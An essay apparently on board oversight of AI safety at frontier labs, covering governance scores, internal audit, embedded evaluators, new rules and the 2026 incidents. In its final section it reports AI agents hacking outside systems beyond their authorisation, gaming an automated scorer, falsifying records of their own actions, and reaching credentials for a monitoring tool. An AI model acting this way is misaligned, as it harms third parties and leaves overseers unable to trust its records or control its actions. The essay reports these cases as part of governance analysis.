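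A company can also earn a high score for weaker oversight than the criterion suggests. OpenAI received 75% for reporting risks to senior management and the board, based on reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of managers. Anthropic received 75% for outside review because it had committed to an outside check of its compliance about once a year. That review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it would show whether people followed the process but not whether the process detects danger.

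The researchers acknowledge that a company can score well for a commitment that is badly designed or not kept. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to publish its test results. Scores can also understate what a company does. For example, nobody could learn from OpenAI's framework that its committee had formally asked for two delays. The scores also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

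The median company scores 20% on governance, while a company that copied its competitors' best governance commitments would score 75%. This gap is the widest of the four areas. It is hard to excuse by saying the science is young, because companies don't need a research breakthrough to name a board committee or decide which reports it receives.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The table applies the same questions to three other developers, using the study's findings on their 2025 frameworks. Percentages are the study's scores.

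| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee for AI risk | 10% or below | 10% or below | 10% or below |
| What directors must see | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework | No specific board report identified | Little or no structured reporting to senior managers or the board (0%) |
| Commitment to stop a model | Weak (25% or below) | Development stops if safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat (50%) | The company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system (50%) |
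| Internal audit | Governance reviews, but no named auditor (10%) | None in the framework (0%) | The company reviews its own compliance (10%) |
| Outside advice | Possible, with no commitment to an independent audit (10%) | Possible, with no commitment to an independent audit (10%) | Possible, with rules on reviewers' access but no commitment to an independent audit (10%) |

The commitments to stop a model bind the company, and the study does not report that any of them gives directors a veto. Meta's is the firmest of the three, but it has a large exception. It would not apply if a competitor's model could already help someone carry out the same attack, because Meta's model would not then "uniquely" enable it. Outside experts may advise the company, but managers could choose them and receive their findings, so directors would not necessarily have advisers of their own.

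The low scores for Google and Meta are weak evidence about what their directors do. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose board has legal power over it, and a framework for AI models may leave that board's role to other documents. Alphabet and Meta are listed companies, so both must have an audit committee of independent directors. Those directors may discuss AI safety at every meeting, or concentrate on financial risk, as Boeing's audit committee did before the 737 MAX crashes. All three companies may have strengthened their frameworks since the study.

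A director can find out what the committee sees and decides by asking for its written remit and the last few safety reports it received. Outsiders cannot do this, so even if an unpublished arrangement works well, the company can drop it without them noticing.

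## Ways to check management's reports, and the rules that now ask for them

Directors of AI companies can check what managers tell them about safety through internal auditors, outside evaluators, and employees who have seen a problem firsthand. None of these checks has much of a track record at AI companies, but European and American rules have begun to call for all of them.

### How an internal audit would work

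Schuett recommends that AI developers divide responsibility for risk the way many large companies do. The teams that build and release a product are responsible for its risks, and specialists in areas such as security advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing this well and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Because auditors don't launch products, they have less reason to play down a bad result.

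The head of internal audit works out where the company faces the most risk and proposes what to examine in the coming months. Once the board approves this plan, the auditors read records, interview staff and repeat some of the checks. They send their findings to the directors and later return to see whether managers have fixed the problems.

Schuett suggests several ways for auditors to find weaknesses in safety tests. They could examine how the company chose its tests, and find out what other developers test for, in case the company has overlooked a danger. They could try to predict later results from earlier ones, to learn how informative the earlier ones are. They could also attend the meetings where testers discuss results, and challenge convenient interpretations. At the imaginary company, an auditor at such a meeting could have asked why the crashed networks were going into a footnote.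 Such an audit would check whether the process detects danger, as well as whether people followed it.

Schuett also describes the drawbacks. Audits take up people's time and can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that could have added weeks or months. Senior managers also tend to find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. A board can make this harder by deciding for itself who leads the audit team, what that person earns and whether to dismiss them. Finally, few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett would hire some experts in each and train them in the other.

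Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That does not prove the auditors caused the improvements, since a well-run company may both hire good auditors and have less fraud. There seems to be no comparable evidence from AI companies, and Schuett himself finds it hard to tell what an audit team would have changed at OpenAI in 2023. Auditors might have caught the reported error about GPT-4's three enhancements, but they could not have stopped employees from threatening to leave.

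### What to audit, how often, and with whose staff

Gomez and colleagues set out the choices a company would face if it accepted Schuett's argument. The table gives their ratings of three things auditors could examine.

| Subject of the audit | Example of a question | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what it can do? | Fast | High | High |
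| The systems around it | Does monitoring pick up misuse in practice? | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Do warnings reach the people who can stop a release? | Slowly | Low | Low |

A board that chose the least expensive audit would choose a governance audit, and would learn mainly whether people followed the process. In the imaginary release, that audit would have found every signature in place. An audit of the model's tests would have been much more likely to find the crashes. Gomez and colleagues think combining all three kinds of audit would give the most durable assurance, at the highest total cost.

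They also compare ways to staff the audit work. A company's own auditors keep its secrets inside the company but depend on it for their careers. An outside firm is more independent, but the company has to give it access to those secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls what each can see.

Audit frequency matters because AI companies release models so often. At one major release every 110 days or so, an annual audit would cover about three releases, all already in use. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend different frequencies for different subjects. For example, a company could review its committees once a year and its tests for dangerous capabilities before each major release.

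The hardest choice is how much to let auditors see. Organisation charts and written policies show only that a process exists. Internal reports show how it should work, while interviews and incident records show how it worked on a particular day. The crashed networks appeared in the test logs, which are among the most sensitive material, along with code and monitoring data. A company can reduce the risk of leaks by letting auditors read this material in a secure room for a limited time, without copying it. An auditor who never sees the logs would have to rely on management's summary, as the directors do.

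### Testing a model or auditing a process

An external evaluator who tests a model gives it tasks and records what it does. This requires access to the model, ideally with some safeguards switched off. An evaluator who audits a process investigates how the company reached a decision, which requires documents, logs and conversations with staff. For the imaginary release, a test might have shown that the model could break into 13 networks, and an audit would have shown why the company had counted 11.

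METR, a nonprofit best known for testing models, did something close to an audit at Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

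To assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR estimated how quickly the company was improving its models. It put the pace at around twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and to build safeguards for the next one.

METR's more useful finding for a board was that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration" from AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public report described a large speed-up, but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with a private version, which METR also read. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR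 calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

As in the imaginary board paper, nobody had to write anything false, because 1.97 is less than 2, but the next version left out the doubt. That doubt also affected a conclusion about safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It is unclear which version Anthropic's directors read, though they could find out by comparing their copy with the private one.

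Outside readers cannot check METR's work in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

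His second reason is serious, since a safety report that made every company go faster would defeat its purpose. But neither reason applies to Anthropic's directors, who must keep the company's secrets anyway and could read METR's evidence in full. The public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is still an improvement because METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

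### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the larger promise that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made on 12 September 2026 to give embedded evaluators ongoing access. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. They can publish findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing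 what it covers.

These terms would let METR check whether people follow Anthropic's safety processes and whether those processes detect danger, but the terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.

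The terms had been in dispute shortly before. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The reporting relies on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with a contract Reuters saw, which barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

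Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the analogy is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their examiners. Anthropic could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, so METR has to consider how a harsh report would affect its future access.

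Money can create a stronger conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, since a consulting firm could lose far more from a damaged partnership than from a missed safety problem.

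In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, doubts that six people are enough. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. Krell is right that six people cannot review everything, but they would not need to if they chose what to examine and Anthropic could not predict their choice. A small random sample would miss some faults, but it would give every team a reason to keep honest records.

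### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. Their assignments, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out, are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
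- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo and Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's processes detect danger, the question directors are least able to answer themselves. Apollo's team will have about two person-years for four specific claims, which makes a serious answer more likely. But thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An evaluator could therefore find that a test works well without learning that managers had skipped it.

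The publication terms are also stricter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. These limits protect OpenAI against gossip, and Sutskever's reliance on second-hand accounts in 2023 shows why that matters. They also give OpenAI some control over evidence that only its employees have.

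According to thezvi, the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging and can talk only to certain people. OpenAI describes the pilot as a first phase and plans a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. That assessment would come closer to what a board needs.

Press accounts of both companies' terms cover what evaluators can see and publish, but not how their findings reach directors. A voluntary accord that both companies signed at the White House in September 2026 promises evaluators' reports to a committee of the board. Even so, directors who did not ask for more could see METR's findings no earlier than the public, and with the same redactions. BP's board avoided this after Texas City by appointing an independent expert who reported to the directors. An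 AI company's board could do it more cheaply by asking for each evaluator's full report and an hour with the people who wrote it, without managers in the room.

### Reports from employees

Employees can warn a board about problems that no auditor thought to look for. The tester who watched the simulated networks crash could have written to the directors the same afternoon if the company had given employees a way to do so.

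A typical anonymous channel is a telephone line or website, often run by an outside firm. It gives the employee a code in place of a name, so investigators can ask further questions without knowing who the employee is. Someone independent of the people involved then investigates, and the directors receive the employee's report and the findings. The channel fails if the report goes first to the manager it concerns. Schuett suggests internal audit as the contact point, because it is independent of management but inside the company, so sensitive information doesn't have to leave.

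Anonymity only partly protects employees who report problems at an AI company. If only three people ran a test, their manager can guess which of them complained about it, so employees also need legal protection against retaliation, such as dismissal or a lost promotion.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public. Developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in a report. In 2023, OpenAI had no such binding duty to pass employees' warnings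 to its directors.

Quarterly reports may still arrive too late. Suppose a company passes reports to its directors every 13 weeks, and an employee raises a concern six weeks before a launch. If the concern is equally likely to fall at any point in the quarter, the directors have a six in 13 chance, or about 46%, of hearing about it before the launch. A board could fix this by asking to see any report about an unreleased model within a few days.

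The law also sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Two crashed test networks might not qualify, even though they made the safety test unreliable. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a weak test may not be illegal. A company that wanted to hear about such problems would have to promise to protect employees who report much smaller concerns.

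Employees also notice how a company treats their colleagues. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may have been justified, but other employees can't easily tell, and some may decide that talking to an outsider isn't worth the risk. A director could ask to review any dismissal of someone who had recently raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator.

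### What experts recommended in 2023

Many specialists already thought AI companies should have such checks before most of these rules existed. In 2023, Schuett and several colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society groups how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with all 50 statements, including that companies should have a board risk committee and an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Support was strongest for practices closer to the technology. For example, 98% agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities before release and let third parties audit them.

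The survey is a useful record of opinion, but it doesn't show that these practices work. The researchers chose whom to invite, and the people who replied may have been those most in favor of such measures. Agreeing with 50 good ideas is also easier when respondents don't have to say which should come first or who should pay.

### What the rules now require

The rules that have followed differ in how firmly they bind companies.

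| Rule | Is it binding? | On whom | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but it offers a way to comply with a binding law | Companies that signed, from August 2025 | Assurance to the board about risk processes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for the largest | Employees' reports to directors |
| White House accord | No | Six companies, from September 2026 | Auditors' and evaluators' reports to a board committee |
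| Illinois law | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Developers covered by the state's law | Safety audits |

The EU code sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code's eighth commitment, companies must decide who oversees serious risks, who manages them, and who assures the board or a similar body that the company's processes are adequate. Internal audit is one way to provide this assurance, but Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets companies choose who does the work and how. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to find another way to show regulators that it complies with the Act.

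Of these rules, this commitment comes closest to requiring someone to tell directors how far they can trust management's account. But a company could meet it while giving little information to the people who control its releases. For example, if OpenAI sent its assurance reports only to the board of its Irish subsidiary, the parent company's directors might never read them.

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page document's four layers:

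- The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and makes sure that the company fixes what the others find.

The last layer should bring evaluators' findings to directors. Under the accord's wording, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee should "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from internal and external auditors and evaluators. OpenAI describes its November pilot as part of meeting the accord, so its Safety and Security Committee should receive the reports of the pilot's evaluators. In the imaginary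 release, directors might have read about the crashes if they had received a report from the testers themselves.

The accord probably requires the most change from Google, Meta and xAI, whose 2025 frameworks said little or nothing about a board committee for AI risk. But it sets no deadline for sending reports to directors, and a one-page summary would count as a report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could help, but it also lets them decide how strict their own auditors should be. Crowell & Moring adds that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

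A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment but no penalty. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would turn several of the accord's principles into law. Some states have moved faster. Illinois will require safety audits from 2028, and California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. If the Illinois auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The audits are also more than a year away, and companies could release several more generations of models before then.

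Binding rules also matter to directors because Delaware's courts treat obedience to the law differently from business risk. Directors who knowingly let a company neglect its SB 53 channel would be in more legal danger than directors who neglected the accord. Reports from that channel may also be among the formal board papers that shareholders can inspect. A director who read a specific warning in those reports and did nothing would find it harder to claim that they had seen no red flags.

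### Capture, secrecy, cost and immature standards

Each of these checks depends to some extent on the company being checked, because managers can influence an auditor's career, an evaluator's access and an employee's job. Schuett proposes using outside checks alongside internal ones, because managers would find it harder to influence all of them at once. This works only if the checks draw on different evidence. In 2023, OpenAI's directors heard from both Sutskever and Murati, but most of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati. Likewise, an auditor and an evaluator who read the same summary of a safety test would both miss any crashes it left out.

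More reports can also overwhelm part-time directors, a problem Schuett calls assurance fatigue. He recommends that the people doing the checks share information and, where appropriate, combine their reports. If managers combined them, though, they could again leave out the awkward parts. The head of internal audit would be a better choice, provided directors could still ask for the originals.

To protect their secrets, companies have good reason to limit what evaluators publish, and sometimes what they see. Anthropic doesn't tell METR how its models are designed, partly because METR's staff may also work for other developers. US nuclear operators accepted inspectors from one another's plants partly because the evaluations stayed confidential. But secrecy is a poor reason to keep findings from directors, as with METR's redacted evidence.

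Even a large audit team would be cheap for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power. According to Lawfare, SB 53's revenue threshold is meant to spare smaller developers, although start-ups dispute that such thresholds protect them from extra work. For the largest companies, which release models under competitive pressure, delay is a bigger problem than the auditors' salaries. A two-week audit before each major release would take up about an eighth of the 110 days between releases, unless the auditors worked alongside the testers.

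The objection about immature standards is harder to answer. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that took decades to write, but Schuett found no established methods for auditing frontier AI and expected any new ones to go out of date quickly. An auditor without a standard can approve almost anything, and a company could then use the approval to reassure its directors and the public. Schuett mentions a similar worry about financial audits, that being seen to have one may matter more than whether it finds anything.

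However, many useful checks don't need a new standard or agreement on how to measure AI safety. These include checking whether a test crashed, whether a review took place, and whether the public and private versions of a report agree. METR found the difference between Anthropic's two reports by reading both and checking the figures. Judging whether a test would catch a dangerous model is much harder, so an auditor's approval should carry less weight on that question.

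A board can also test the auditors. It could ask someone outside the release team to copy an old set of test files, plant a known fault in the copy, such as two crashed networks out of 20, and give it to the auditors without telling them about the fault. If they missed the fault, the directors would know not to rely on them for the next release. Finding it would not prove that they could spot an unfamiliar danger.

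## What the incidents of 2026 showed about who knew, and when

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser) broke into several organisations' systems while their developers were training or testing them. The developers later published enough dates to show how news of some of these failures spread. In the two best-documented cases, both at OpenAI, managers took one week in one case and nearly eight weeks in the other to discover what had happened, and until then even an honest manager could not have told the board.

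### Four dates for each incident

The table gives the earliest known date for each step.

| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | First report outside the company | First known report to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | By 21 July (exact date unpublished) |
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the Australian government | Unpublished |
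| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Unclear | 30 July, to the public | None known |
| Google's test | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September | None known |

There is only one clue about when any of these boards learned of the incidents. In a post on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" its Safety and Security Committee on new controls over its research systems. It had discovered its agents' role only a day earlier, so the committee can't have had many briefings by then, but it had probably had at least one.

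Much less is known about Anthropic and Google. Anthropic disclosed in July that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news agency, reported that three organisations were affected and that the breaches dated back to April. More than three months passed between the first breach and the public disclosure. Without a discovery date, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was slow to notice or slow to report. The same is true of Google, which confirmed in September that an incident had occurred during a test in May.

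Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also admitted to such breaches, and that both Meta and Anthropic did so in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have prompted them to search their old tests for breaches, or made it riskier to stay silent about ones they already knew of.

### Warnings that never reached OpenAI's leaders

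Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives the main dates:

- Around 26 May: An internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
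- 5 July: Staff investigating an outage found that agents had compromised an internal system. They took it offline and tightened the controls.
- 7 July: Cybersecurity tests resumed.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- 17 July: OpenAI, which was a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
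- 19 July: A security tool at OpenAI raised another alert.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It writes that in early July the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If a director had asked on 17 July whether an OpenAI model had attacked another company, management could honestly have answered that it knew of no such attack.

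This case is closer to NASA's, where engineers' doubts grew weaker as they were passed up to senior managers. It does not fit economic models in which managers know the facts and choose what to share.

A strict deadline for telling the board would have helped only if it had covered failures inside the company. Under a 24-hour rule like Boeing's, OpenAI's directors would have heard about the Hugging Face attack by 21 July, roughly when they did hear. If the rule had also covered internal failures, they would have heard about the compromised internal system by 6 July, a day before the tests resumed and five days before the break-in. Part-time directors would probably not have recognised a danger that the company's specialists had missed, but they could have asked whether anyone understood why the agents had compromised the system, and insisted on an answer before the tests resumed.

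OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this attack, so a fairer test would use incidents its engineers had never seen. An alert also won't help if staff decide to carry on, as they did on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false should pause the activity. The company also plans to clarify who can stop a test and which teams must respond, but its list of planned changes includes no deadline for telling the directors.

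Directors also need to know whether agents could interfere with the monitoring. On 19 July, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The tool had raised its alert less than three hours earlier. If the agents had obtained those credentials before the alert and managed to block it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

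### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

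OpenAI thus took up to 55 of the 84 days to discover the breach, and at least 29 to tell anyone outside the company. More candour could have shortened only the second period. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to get the facts right is reasonable, but managers could give the same reason for keeping a board waiting.

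In July, OpenAI had moved much faster. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. The Hugging Face attack was more serious and already public, which may explain the difference. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare breach.

On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its review to date had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare breach was by then almost six weeks old, and OpenAI had apparently not found it yet. The statement may still have been true, because the Medicare breach was smaller. But directors could not have judged how much reassurance to take from it without knowing how many runs OpenAI had reviewed and how many were left.

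The Australian government was slow to pass on the warning too. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. Bot Mutiny, citing *The Guardian*, reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it then. A company's board can also learn of a warning late if it goes to a shared mailbox or an appendix instead of to a named director who has to respond.

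On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases where its models act against its intentions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can protect a victim that has not yet fixed its systems, but it does not justify keeping the news from directors.

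### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the Hugging Face attack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were asked to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI chose this period.

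The investigators had good access to the agents' records. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR as saying that OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The company then invited the investigators back twice because of limitations in the data, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. METR took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

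Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. On 21 July, the company had written that all the evidence suggested its models were intent on finding the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. A board that believed the first account might have asked only for stronger barriers around the test. Under the second account, it also has reason to doubt the test scores.

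They also found that agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, which makes it harder to check a safety process from its records. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and where the agents explained themselves, their stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. Even so, an internal auditor who reads test logs would need to compare them with records that the agents cannot alter.

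The investigators' remit did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. Their work therefore cannot establish who knew about the alert on 27 June, when executives first understood the danger, what directors heard or whether the fixes work. Apart from Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI is the only source for most of the dates in this attack. Forlini points out that even the company's 37-page report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

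The METR and Redwood report discloses its limits and is far more detailed than the published summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, but it covers the actions of the agents rather than those of managers. A board could commission its own inquiry into who saw each warning and whom they told, as BP's board commissioned the Baker Panel. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That access would help explain the agents' behaviour, but establishing who knew what would also require internal messages and interviews with executives.

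### Pauses and a release held back

OpenAI also halted or delayed its own work several times in response to safety information. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that drove the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities as signs of growing risk. *Path to Astra* records that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

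In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that stops at every obstacle is safer but less useful. Associated Press reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns.

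OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it is the best evidence from 2026 that internal safety information can stop a release. The pauses in training, by contrast, came largely after something had gone wrong. A wish for good publicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation for OpenAI's decision. The company had a reason to look careful, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, but *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and a company loses sales by holding back a new model.

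It is less clear that directors had much to do with any of these decisions.

| Decision | Who made or announced it | Known role of the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Let the test continue, 27 June | On-call staff | None |
| Stop the tests and the model, 20–25 July | The company announced it | Briefings for the Safety and Security Committee on new controls |
| Pause some training, August | The company announced it | Unclear |
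| Pause training of the most advanced models, September | The company announced it | Unclear |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The head of safety systems explained it | Unclear |

Managers probably made most of these decisions. OpenAI's July post describes the company imposing the controls and briefing the committee on them. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions the directors in its account of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays before, so it may have asked for this one in private.

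If managers held the model back on their own initiative, that reflects well on their judgement. But it is no evidence that the directors could have stopped a release that managers wanted, because in this case the directors and managers would have agreed.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak says he was the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

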